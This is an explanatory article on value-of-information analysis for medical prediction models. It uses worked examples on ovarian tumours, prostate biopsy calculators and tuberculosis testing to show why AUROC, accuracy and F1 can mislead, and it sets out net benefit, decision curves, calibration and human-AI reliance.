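# Why accurate predictions may not improve clinical decisions: value of information in medical AI

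## How a prediction's value is calculated from the decision it informs

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which a piece of information improves the expected outcome of a decision. In medicine, the information is usually a test result or an estimate of a patient's risk, and machine-learning models now produce many such estimates from scans, laboratory results and health records. Developers mostly judge these models by their accuracy, or how well their outputs match what patients turn out to have. But a patient gains from a prediction only if it leads someone to act differently and that action turns out better. A mediocre model that improves decisions can therefore be more valuable than an accurate one that leaves them unchanged.

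The whole calculation starts with a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease without knowing if the patient has it.

### The choice without a test

The doctor starts from a pre-test probability, p, which is the chance that the patient has the disease before any test or prediction. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit b compared with no treatment. Treating a patient who does not have it brings a harm l (for "loss"), such as side effects, expense or an unnecessary operation. Both are measured in utility, a common scale for how good or bad outcomes are. Leaving a patient untreated counts as zero, even for sick patients who do badly without treatment, because b already measures the improvement over that outcome.

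The expected utility of treating is p·b − (1−p)·l. If this is above zero the doctor should treat, and if it is below zero the doctor should not. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the probability at which the two actions are equally good, the treatment threshold:

treatment threshold = l / (l + b)

The fallback action is what the doctor would do based on p alone. The doctor would treat none of the patients who look like this one if p is below the threshold, and all of them if it is above.

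A decision threshold reflects how the harm of unnecessary treatment is weighed against the benefit of necessary treatment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced rather than conservative surgery once that probability reaches 10%. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour, which implies that the harm of an unnecessary operation is a ninth of the benefit of a necessary one. For the same disease and surgery, clinicians from different countries weighed these consequences differently, putting the threshold anywhere from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

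### What following a test adds

Now suppose the doctor can order a test or consult a model that flags some patients and clears the rest. The doctor treats only the patients it flags. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of patients with the condition who are flagged, and specificity (Sp) is the share of patients without it who are cleared.

If p is below the threshold, the fallback is to treat nobody, which scores zero. Following the test means treating a fraction p·Se of patients who are sick and a fraction (1−p)(1−Sp) who are healthy. The gain per patient is

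p·Se·b − (1−p)·(1−Sp)·l

If p is above the threshold, the fallback is to treat everybody, and the test makes a difference only to the patients it clears. The healthy ones among them, (1−p)·Sp, escape the harm of treatment. The sick ones, p·(1−Se), lose its benefit. The gain is

(1−p)·Sp·l − p·(1−Se)·b

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write these two expressions as a single function and call it the value of diagnostic information. In both expressions, sensitivity and specificity are always multiplied by factors that a test's developer does not control: how common the disease is, how much treatment helps and how much it harms.

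Either expression can be negative, which means that following the test does more harm than good. A doctor who is free to ignore the test can avoid that loss by taking the fallback action, so the test's value to that doctor is the larger of the expression and zero.

When should the doctor ignore a result? That depends on the probability of disease once the result is in, which Bayes' rule supplies. After a positive result it is

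Se·p / [Se·p + (1−Sp)·(1−p)]

This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. After a negative result the probability of disease is

(1−Se)·p / [(1−Se)·p + Sp·(1−p)]

The negative predictive value is one minus the probability of disease after a negative result. If both post-test probabilities lie on the same side of the treatment threshold, the doctor should do the same thing whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing even before subtracting its cost.

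In *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, Allenbrand (2026) proves this for any finite set of actions. With two actions, treating and not treating, the argument can be shown on a graph of the best action's expected utility against the probability of disease. The line is flat at zero while not treating is best, then bends upward at the threshold, where treating becomes better. A test replaces the probability p with a higher or lower one, and the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is still p. The average utility after the test is never lower than the utility at p. If both probabilities are on the same side of the bend, it equals the utility at p and the doctor has gained nothing. If they are on opposite sides, it is higher.

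A test is most valuable when p is exactly at the threshold. Below the threshold, the fallback is to treat nobody, so more sick patients go untreated as p rises, and the test would catch most of them. Above the threshold, the fallback is to treat everybody, so the test helps by sparing healthy patients from treatment, and there are fewer of them as p rises. At the threshold, the two expressions are equal, and both reduce to p·b·(Se + Sp − 1). The term in brackets is the Youden index, a common one-number summary of a test.

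### One test, four thresholds

In a group of 1,000 patients, the pre-test probability of disease is 10%, and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The test flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without the disease and clears the other 810. The benefit of treating one sick patient, b, is set to 1 unit. The rows differ only in the harm of unnecessary treatment and the threshold it determines.

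| Treatment threshold | Harm l | Fallback action | Gain from obeying the test | Value if the doctor may ignore it | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.111 | either | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.0204 | treat everybody | 6.5 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | treat everybody | −1.8 | 0 | 9.1 |

At a treatment threshold of 10%, the test finds 90 sick patients, a benefit of 90 units, and leads to 90 unnecessary treatments that each do a ninth of a unit of harm, so the net benefit is 80 units. At a threshold of 50%, an unnecessary treatment does as much harm as a necessary one does good, so the harms and benefits cancel out. Half of the flagged patients have the disease, so at this threshold a positive result leaves the doctor indifferent between treating and not treating.

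With a treatment threshold of 2%, a doctor without the test would treat all 1,000 patients. Using the test spares 810 healthy people a small harm, a gain of 16.5 units, but wrongly withholds treatment from 10 sick people, a loss of 10 units. With a threshold of 1%, the gain falls to 8.2 units, which is less than the loss. A patient with a negative result still has a 1.2% chance of disease (10 in 820), which is above the 1% threshold, so a negative result should not stop treatment.

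The last column gives the most that any test could add. At the 50% threshold, this test adds nothing but a perfect one would add 100 units, so a better test would be well worth having. This test also adds nothing at 1%, but there treating everybody is already so close to the best possible policy that a perfect test would add only 9 units. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* calls the ratio of a prediction's value to that of a perfect prediction relative utility. Here it is 80% at the 10% threshold, about 36% at 2%, and zero at 1% and 50%.

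The value of an improvement in accuracy also depends on the treatment threshold. Allenbrand shows that where the doctor acts on the result, extra sensitivity is worth p·b and extra specificity is worth (1−p)·l. One percentage point more sensitivity finds one more sick patient per thousand, which is worth one unit. One point more specificity spares nine healthy patients from treatment, which is worth nine units at the 50% threshold, one unit at 10%, and less than a fifth of a unit at 2%. At the 1% threshold, raising sensitivity from 90% to 91% is worth nothing, because the doctor should still treat after a negative result. The test has no value at that threshold until sensitivity passes roughly 91.8%.

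### When a test is worth its own cost

Tests cost money and time, and some of them hurt. Write c for the cost and harm of testing one patient, in the same units as b. The test is then worth doing only when its value exceeds c, which limits it to a range of pre-test probabilities:

lower limit = [(1−Sp)·l + c] / [(1−Sp)·l + Se·b]

upper limit = [Sp·l − c] / [Sp·l + (1−Se)·b]

Below the lower limit, called the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper limit, called the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. If the test is free, a positive result raises the probability of disease for a patient at the lower limit exactly to the treatment threshold, and a negative result lowers it exactly to that threshold for a patient at the upper limit. For patients outside these limits, neither result can move the probability as far as the treatment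 threshold.

For a 10% treatment threshold, the 90% test is worth doing at any p between 1.2% and 50% if testing has no cost or harm. If the combined cost and harm of each test is a hundredth of b, the range narrows to 2.3–45%. At a twentieth of b it is 6.7–25%, and at 0.08b it shrinks to the threshold, where the test's value before subtracting this burden is 80 units per thousand patients. Some real tests have burdens this large. Böttcher and Felder put the cost and harm of a transrectal ultrasound for prostate cancer at a tenth of b, based on a urologist's statement that he or she would do at most ten of them to find one cancer, even if the ultrasound were perfect. With that burden, the 90% test would never be worth doing for a doctor with a 10% threshold.

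We can also hold p fixed and calculate the thresholds at which the test is worth using. If the test is free, these range from one minus the negative predictive value to the positive predictive value. For the patients in the table, the range is 1.2% to 50%, which is why the test had no value at either end of the table.

Real guidelines contain such ranges, sometimes without the reasoning that would justify them. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease when its probability was under 15%, to use non-invasive tests from 15% to 85%, and to diagnose on clinical grounds above that. It argued that these tests have a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, so 15% of results are wrong, and outside the range doctors make fewer errors by not testing. The formulas give exactly the same limits when sensitivity and specificity are both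 85%, c is zero and b equals l. Böttcher and Felder point out that the argument therefore assumes that testing costs nothing and that treating a healthy person does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. They also find that a benefit 1.9 times the harm, together with realistic test costs, gives nearly the same range. The guideline's range may therefore be reasonable, even though its stated argument ignores test costs and the relative size of treatment's benefit and harm.

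The range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile can vary widely with the treatment threshold, as it does in tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that gave clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and inferred treatment thresholds from their choices. For inpatients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was about 80% if the patient was stable and 3.4% if unstable. Testing with Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid genetic test, therefore made sense between 8.2% and 97% for the stable patient and between 0.08% and 23% for the unstable one. At a probability of 50%, clinicians should test the stable patient but treat the unstable one without testing.

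The same review shows a weakness in the method, because people disagree about the treatment threshold. Calculated from the mortality and side effects of tuberculosis and its treatment, the threshold is around 2–3%, but most physicians, when asked directly, say they would not treat below 20–50%. Regret seems to explain part of the gap, since clinicians appear to mind a death caused by their own unnecessary treatment more than a death from a disease they failed to treat. In a small Rwandan study, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that participants gave by intuition. If a patient has a 10% probability of tuberculosis, a doctor using the calculated threshold would treat without a test, so testing could only help by sparing healthy people the drugs, whereas a doctor using the physicians' threshold would not treat, so testing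 could only help by finding cases. The value of information therefore always depends on how someone weighs the outcomes, and the calculation cannot determine whose weighting to use.

### From tornadoes to treatment thresholds

The first part of the formula comes from a dispute about the weather. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells what followed. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert had pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. (The test in the table has the same trouble: it is right about 900 patients in 1,000, and so is a rule that declares everyone healthy.)

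The logician Charles Sanders Peirce replied that same year with a two-page note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He proposed scoring forecasts by their average profit, counting a gain *b* for each event correctly predicted and a loss *l* for each false alarm. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 28 correctly predicted a tornado and 72 were false alarms, so his average profit is (28*b* − 72*l*)/2,803. This is positive for anyone who gains more than about 2.6 times as much from a justified precaution as they lose from a needless one, which means anyone whose threshold for taking shelter is a tornado probability below 28%. Always predicting "no tornado" is more accurate, but its average profit is zero.

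Peirce's expression is the below-threshold formula. Böttcher and Felder note that he left out the case in which people would take precautions by default. Nichols, writing about rain forecasts in 1890, came closer to the full idea. According to Murphy, he compared the results of decisions based on official forecasts with those of decisions based on "popular information concerning the weather", which were effectively the fallback action. Nichols also saw that the greater the gain from a correct warning relative to the loss from a false one, the lower the probability that justifies giving a warning.

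Economists later worked out the general theory. Gould (1974), in *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information*, compared the expected utility of the best decision with information and without it, and Böttcher and Felder place their own method in that tradition. Health economists now use the same comparison to estimate the value of research that would remove or reduce uncertainty about whether a test should be adopted.

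In a 1975 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied thresholds to the decision whether to treat a patient, weighing the harms of treatment against its benefits. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a testing threshold and a test-treatment threshold, with testing recommended only when the probability of disease lies between them. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin took net benefit from Peirce's work. It is the below-threshold formula with b set to one.

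Pauker and Kassirer fixed the benefit and harm of treatment and asked which patients to test. Vickers and Elkin fixed the probability of disease and asked at which treatment thresholds a test is useful. Böttcher and Felder let both the pre-test probability and the treatment threshold vary, and mapped which test or combination of tests has the most value after costs for each pair of values. Their maps include strategies such as "treat only if both tests are positive" and "treat if either is". The order of the tests doesn't change the information they provide, but it does affect the cost, because a well-chosen first test often makes the second unnecessary. When costs are included, a less informative test can be a better choice than a more informative one. Böttcher and Felder assume that two tests err independently of each other given the patient's true condition, but acknowledge that results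 may be correlated in practice.

### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on medical AI usually lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Most models output a risk between 0 and 100%, which a user can turn into a flag by choosing a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

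In a study of 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of them malignant, the ADNEX model had an AUROC of 0.91. This means that if we randomly chose one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model would have a 91% chance of giving the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues think researchers should always report AUROC. They argue that it measures how well a model ranks patients however rare the disease is, and so reject the common complaint that it is misleading for rare diseases.

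The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this by dividing every risk that ADNEX produces by 100. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.91, but no woman now has a predicted risk above 1%, and a surgeon using a 10% threshold would never recommend advanced surgery. The altered model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match observed frequencies, and it is useless at that threshold.

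AUROC does not account for the harm of unnecessary treatment, the benefit of necessary treatment, or the fallback action. Counting ties as half, the 90% test has an AUROC of 0.90 in every row of the table, but its value ranges from 80 units to zero. Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful", and that good discrimination and calibration do not by themselves justify using a model to guide decisions.

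Researchers often choose a cut-off by maximising the Youden index, which treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important. Van Calster and colleagues observe that this amounts to assuming a treatment threshold equal to the prevalence of the disease. The value curve peaks at that threshold, which is the only one where the index measures a test's value. At other thresholds, the index weights sensitivity and specificity wrongly. In ovarian surgery, 49% of the women studied had malignant tumours but clinicians' thresholds ran from 5% to 40%, so the assumption fails across the whole range.

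### An ideal user and a real one

The calculation so far assumes that the doctor turns every result into the correct post-test probability and acts on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses such an ideal decision-maker as a benchmark, because no real user of the same information can be expected to do better. Realised value is the gain patients get, given how clinicians and services respond. It is usually smaller than the ideal value and, unlike the ideal value, can be negative, because real doctors sometimes act on information they should ignore.

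In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express realised value as the marginal value of the AI's information minus a behavioural penalty for how the actual user handles the advice. The marginal value is what an ideal user could gain from the information on top of what they already know. AI assistance makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

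The marginal value can differ greatly from the value of the model on its own. At the 50% threshold, the 90% test was worth nothing by itself. But if the doctor already has the result of one such test, and a model supplies a second with independent errors, the doctor can treat only the patients whom both flag. That means treating 81 of the 100 sick and 9 of the 900 healthy, for a gain of 72 units. If the model repeated the first test, it would add nothing. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards, so a model's performance by itself is a poor guide to what it will add for a doctor who already knows something. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a similar quantity, complementary information value, which measures how much a signal could improve on the decisions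 people already make.

The behavioural penalty that Amin and colleagues study most closely comes from correlation neglect, the habit of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Suppose a doctor's treatment threshold is 60%, so that treating a sick patient gains 1 unit and treating a healthy one loses 1.5 units. A positive laboratory result raises a patient's probability of disease from 10% to 50%, and the doctor rightly holds off. An AI system then flags the same patient, but its flag is based on the same laboratory result and adds no new information. A doctor who mistakes the flag for an independent second opinion will raise the probability from 50% to 90% and treat. Across 1,000 patients, this doctor treats 90 sick people for a gain of 90 units and 90 healthy people for a loss of 135, ending up 45 units worse off than with no AI, whereas an ideal user would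 ignore the flag and lose nothing.

In their model, the damage depends on how much the doctor's evidence overlaps with the AI's. With little overlap, even a doctor who double-counts does better with the AI than without it. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With a lot of overlap, the assisted doctor is never the best option, and either the doctor or the AI should decide alone. These results assume that the doctor keeps making the same mistake however good the AI becomes, but real clinicians may learn. Still, Amin and colleagues cite an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did make radiologists' diagnoses worse under some conditions.

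Doctors can also err by responding too little. At the 10% threshold, the test in the table is worth 80 units if doctors follow it, 40 if they act on a random half of its flags, and nothing if they act on none because they distrust the model or never open the alert. The test's sensitivity and specificity are 90% in all three cases.

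## Two prostate biopsy models: why equal or higher accuracy can mean lower value

Doctors usually offer a biopsy to men with a raised blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. Most of these men have no cancer, or a slow-growing one that needs no treatment, and the biopsy is painful and can cause infection. To help men at low risk avoid a biopsy, researchers have built calculators that estimate a man's risk of cancer from his PSA and other details.

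*Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* (Nam, Kattan and colleagues, 2011) compared two calculators in 2,130 men who had a biopsy at one of five centres. One calculator used data from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT), and the other came from Sunnybrook hospital in Toronto. The biopsies found cancer in 867 men (40.7%). In 403 of them the cancer was aggressive, with a score of 7 or more on the Gleason scale, which grades how abnormal the cells look. The Sunnybrook calculator ranked the men better than the PCPT one, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61 for any cancer and 0.72 against 0.67 for aggressive cancer.

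Sunnybrook was also miscalibrated, though. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decision curve analysis* that a doctor who knows only these facts cannot tell which model to use, or whether to use either. The facts don't show whether Sunnybrook's better ranking makes up for its miscalibration, or whether 0.61 is high enough.

### Calibration

In a calibrated model, 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. Van Calster and colleagues define four levels of calibration, from loosest to strictest. The first compares only the total number of events predicted with the number that occurred. In the ovarian tumour study, ADNEX predicted about 353 malignant tumours among the 894 women, but 434 had one, so on average the model underestimated the risk. The second level also checks the spread of the predictions, because an overconfident model gives risks that are too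 close to 0 and 100%. ADNEX's spread was about right.

The third level requires that the event rate among patients given the same predicted risk equal that risk. Researchers check this with a calibration plot of observed frequencies against predicted risks. The strictest level requires predicted and observed risks to match for every combination of patient characteristics in the model, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable.

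### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit captures errors of ranking and calibration together, by counting what happens to patients when doctors act on the model. For *n* patients and a treatment threshold *t*, it is

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1−t)

Net benefit is the below-threshold value formula with b set to one, so it is measured in true positives. A net benefit of 0.15 is equivalent to finding 15 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

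The threshold sets both the weight of a false positive and the predicted risk at which a patient is flagged. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* derives the formula from the utilities of the four possible outcomes, assuming that the predictions are calibrated. This assumption matters because a doctor should act when a patient's true risk reaches the threshold, but can see only the predicted risk.

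Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through an imaginary study of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker flags 72 men, including 22 of the 25. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as a ninth of a cancer found. Per 100 men, the net benefit is

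- biopsy everyone: 25 − 75/9 = 16.7
- follow the marker: 22 − 50/9 = 16.4
- biopsy nobody: 0

Using the marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers, which matter slightly more at this threshold. At a threshold of 5% the gap is wider, with a net benefit of 19.4 for the marker and 21.1 for biopsying everyone. At 20% the marker is better, with 9.5 against 6.25.

A decision curve plots these results across a range of thresholds, with one line for each model or test, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. The highest line at a given threshold is the best policy for a doctor who uses that threshold. In this example, the marker's line is highest at thresholds between 10.7% and 30.6%.

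These limits come from the predictive values, as they did for the 90% test. Three of the 28 men the marker clears have aggressive cancer (10.7%), as do 22 of the 72 it flags (30.6%). A risk model's predictive values change with the threshold because it clears and flags different patients at each one. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that the same rule applies at each threshold separately.

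### Neither model beat a biopsy for everyone

In the study by Nam and colleagues, 40.7% of the men had cancer, so without a model, the default at any threshold below 40.7% is to biopsy everyone. Neither model beat that policy at thresholds below 30%. Above 30%, Sunnybrook did better than PCPT. For aggressive cancer alone, Sunnybrook did better than PCPT from a threshold of 15%, but Nam and colleagues still concluded that neither model added clinical benefit below 30%.

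Vickers and colleagues note that few men would require a risk of cancer as high as 30% before agreeing to a biopsy. Sunnybrook's higher AUROC therefore had no value for almost all men, because the best policy was to biopsy everyone without using either calculator.

To be more useful than a biopsy for everyone at a 10% threshold, a model had to identify a group in which fewer than one man in ten had cancer, from a population in which four in ten did. This is hard for models that rank patients as weakly as these two.

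Using a miscalibrated model can be worse than using no model. A model that overestimates risk flags people whose true risk is below the threshold. If it flags enough of them, using it is worse than treating nobody, which is most likely to happen at thresholds above the prevalence. A model that underestimates risk misses people who should be treated, so using it can be worse than treating everyone. Hoessly notes that this is most likely at thresholds below the prevalence, where nearly all the reasonable thresholds for prostate biopsy lay in this study.

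Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg write in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019) that one model in this study did worse than biopsying everyone because it underestimated risk. That explanation fits PCPT, which underestimated the lower risks of aggressive cancer. Sunnybrook slightly overestimated them, and a model that overestimates risk spares too few men a biopsy, so its failure at low thresholds was probably due more to poor ranking of men by risk. Nam and colleagues called for research to raise the calculators' AUROCs.

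*Performance characteristics of binary tests and continuous prediction models* illustrates how much miscalibration alone can reduce a model's value. It compares models with the same AUROC of 0.75 for a disease that 20% of patients have. At a 10% threshold, the calibrated model gains 12.5 units per 1,000 patients over treating everyone, while a model that overestimates risk gains only 4.9.

A Swedish screening study found the same conflict between ranking and calibration in a later pair of prostate calculators. In *External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator*, the Rotterdam calculator had an AUROC of 0.74 for clinically significant cancer, against 0.70 for the other calculator. But 18% of the men had such a cancer, and the median predicted risk was 3.3% with the Rotterdam calculator and 20% with the other. Three-quarters of the men had a Rotterdam risk of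 about 7% or less. A doctor who relied on those risks and used a 10% threshold would not have biopsied any of these men.

Newer models use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and seem to do much better. In *Integrating Prostate-Specific Antigen Density and Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System Scores*, models that combined a score from the scan with PSA relative to prostate size beat both default policies at most thresholds between about 5% and 60%. But the scan is itself a burden, and Vickers and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a urologist might accept at most about 30 scans to find one aggressive cancer, even if MRI were perfect. For that urologist, a decision curve that ignores this burden overstates the model's net benefit by about 33 units per 1,000 men.

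### Two tests with the same accuracy

Sunnybrook and PCPT differ in both ranking and calibration, which makes it hard to see what each contributes. A simpler comparison removes the difference in accuracy altogether. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that two tests are available:

- Test X has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It flags 475 of the ill patients and 200 of the healthy ones.
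- Test Y has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 300 of the ill patients and 25 of the healthy ones.

Each test classifies 775 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so both have an accuracy of 77.5%. For a test with only two results, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so both have an AUROC of 0.775. The table shows each test's net benefit per 1,000 patients at three treatment thresholds.

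| Threshold | Weight of a false positive | Treat everyone | Treat nobody | Follow X | Follow Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 500 − 125 = 375 | 0 | 475 − 50 = 425 | 300 − 6.25 = 293.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 − 500 = 0 | 0 | 475 − 200 = 275 | 300 − 25 = 275 |
| 80% | 4 | 500 − 2,000 = −1,500 | 0 | 475 − 800 = −325 | 300 − 100 = 200 |

At a 20% threshold, a doctor without a test would treat everyone. Compared with that, following X gains 50 units and following Y loses 81. At an 80% threshold, the doctor would treat nobody. Compared with treating nobody, following Y gains 200 units and following X loses 325.

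X finds 175 more ill patients than Y but also leads to 175 more unnecessary treatments. X is therefore the better test whenever an unnecessary treatment does less harm than a necessary one does good, which means at every threshold below 50%. The two tests have equal value only at a threshold of 50%, which is also the prevalence.

### When one source of information is always better

We can sometimes tell that one test is at least as good as another without knowing the threshold, using a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. It applies when people interpret results correctly and choose the best action. Then test A is at least as good as test B for every possible decision if, and only if, someone could produce B's results by adding noise to A's.

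Adding noise means randomly changing A's results, with fixed probabilities and without looking at the patient again. If a laboratory replaced one in ten of X's results with a coin toss, the sensitivity would fall to 90.5% and the specificity to 59%. No doctor, whatever their threshold, should prefer this noisy version to X. One half of the theorem is easy to see, since anyone who has A could simulate B by adding noise and so cannot be worse off with A. The more surprising half is that if adding noise to A cannot produce B, then B is better for at least one decision.

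To turn X into Y, the laboratory would report a positive for some share *r* of X's positive results and some share *q* of its negative ones. To match Y's results, these shares would have to satisfy

0.95r + 0.05q = 0.60 (for ill patients)

0.40r + 0.60q = 0.05 (for healthy patients)

The only solution is r = 0.65 and q = −0.35, which is impossible because a probability can't be negative. Turning Y into X is also impossible, because it would require reporting a positive for 135% of Y's positive results. Neither test is a noisy version of the other, so neither is better for every decision.

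The reason is that noise can weaken a test result but never strengthen it. After a negative result, a patient's chance of being ill is 7.7% with X (25 in 325) and 29.6% with Y, so adding noise to Y cannot make its negatives as reassuring as X's. After a positive result, the chance is 70.4% with X and 92.3% with Y, so adding noise to X cannot make its positives as convincing as Y's.

If one model is better than another in Blackwell's sense, its AUROC is at least as high, but the reverse isn't always true. So even if both calculators had been perfectly calibrated, we couldn't conclude from Sunnybrook's higher AUROC alone that every doctor should prefer it.

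Miscalibration does not always destroy information. If ADNEX's risks were all divided by 100, a user who knew this could multiply them by 100 to recover the original risks. A hospital can often correct a miscalibrated model by recalibrating it on its own patients, which changes the predicted risks but not their order. Weak ranking is harder to fix and usually requires better predictors.

### Which measures to report

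*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, assesses 32 performance measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Second, it should either describe purely statistical performance or weigh the consequences of errors correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

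Accuracy and similar summaries of correct and incorrect flags fail the first criterion at most thresholds that doctors would use. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its predicted risks moved closer to the truth and all the strictly proper measures improved, but most of these summaries got worse. Anyone choosing by accuracy at a 10% threshold would have picked the original version, which had the worse probabilities.

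The guidance recommends that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The AUROC and calibration help developers see how to improve a model, and net benefit shows whether doctors should use it.

AUROC and net benefit can give quite different impressions of the same model. ADNEX's AUROC of 0.91 looks excellent. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of 443 units per 1,000 women. Advanced surgery for all of them would have had a net benefit of 428. The size of this gain, about 14 units, could not have been inferred from the AUROC. The gain is worth having because it is equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, with no extra missed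 cancers.

The F1 score is common in machine learning and has spread quickly in medicine. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found fewer than 100 medical papers that mentioned an F score in 2013 and nearly 3,000 in 2023. F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, which works out as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

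The measure leaves out both the healthy patients whom the test correctly clears and the treatment threshold. Assel and Vickers applied it to four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have and that becomes incurable if doctors miss it. They assumed that most clinicians would do a biopsy at a risk of 5–10%.

| Policy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit per 1,000 at a 10% threshold |
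|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 100% | 0% | 33% | 111 |
| Specific test | 60% | 90% | 60% | 111 |
| Sensitive test | 90% | 60% | 51% | 144 |
| Highly sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 48% | 146 |
| Extremely sensitive test | 99% | 47% | 48% | 151 |

The specific test has the highest F1 score, but at a 10% threshold it is no better than biopsying everyone, and at 5% it is clearly worse. The extremely sensitive test has the highest net benefit at both thresholds. It requires about four more biopsies than the highly sensitive test for each extra cancer it finds, and these clinicians would accept at least ten.

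The F score has a setting, β, that can give sensitivity more weight, but the right β depends on the prevalence as well as on the harms and benefits. An analyst would have to know all of them in advance. Assel and Vickers found that with β at 3, the F score ranks all four tests correctly at 20% prevalence. At 12.5% prevalence, the extremely sensitive test still scores higher than the sensitive test, although the sensitive test now has the higher net benefit at a 10% threshold. Hardly anyone adjusts β in practice. A search for "F1 score" returned 13,531 papers, and one for "F2 score" returned 88.

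Test X has an F1 score of 81% and test Y has 73%, so F1 favours X even at the 80% threshold, where following X loses 325 units. If the analyst relabels the data so that being healthy is the "positive" outcome, the two scores swap, even though the tests and patients are the same.

### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose, which makes some researchers uneasy. Vickers and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective, so they plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which requires agreement only on which thresholds would be unreasonable. They imagine a urologist who would not biopsy anyone with a risk below 5%, because about 5% of 70-year-olds have high-grade cancer and around 4% of biopsies cause an infection. The urologist also doubts that many patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. If one policy is best at every threshold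 from 5% to 20%, nobody needs to settle on an exact figure. In their 2019 guide, they add that a doctor with no idea of a threshold could not use a risk model, because they would not know what to do with a predicted risk of 40%.

This works well when one line is highest across the whole range. When the lines cross within the range, as the blood marker's does at 10.7%, the best option depends on whose preferences count. The guide then advises calling the model unproven, or useful only for people with particular preferences. It also warns against choosing a threshold because the model does best there. For the prostate calculators, that would mean asking men to wait until their risk reached 30% before having a biopsy, because the calculators work better at that threshold.

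A second objection, from *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024), is that a decision curve applies each threshold to the whole study population, which assumes that a patient's threshold is unrelated to how well the model performs for that patient. Suppose that younger men want a biopsy at lower risks than older men do, and that the model ranks younger men badly. The curve at 5% would then overstate the model's value to the men who hold that threshold. Separate curves for younger and older men would show this, if the study were large enough.

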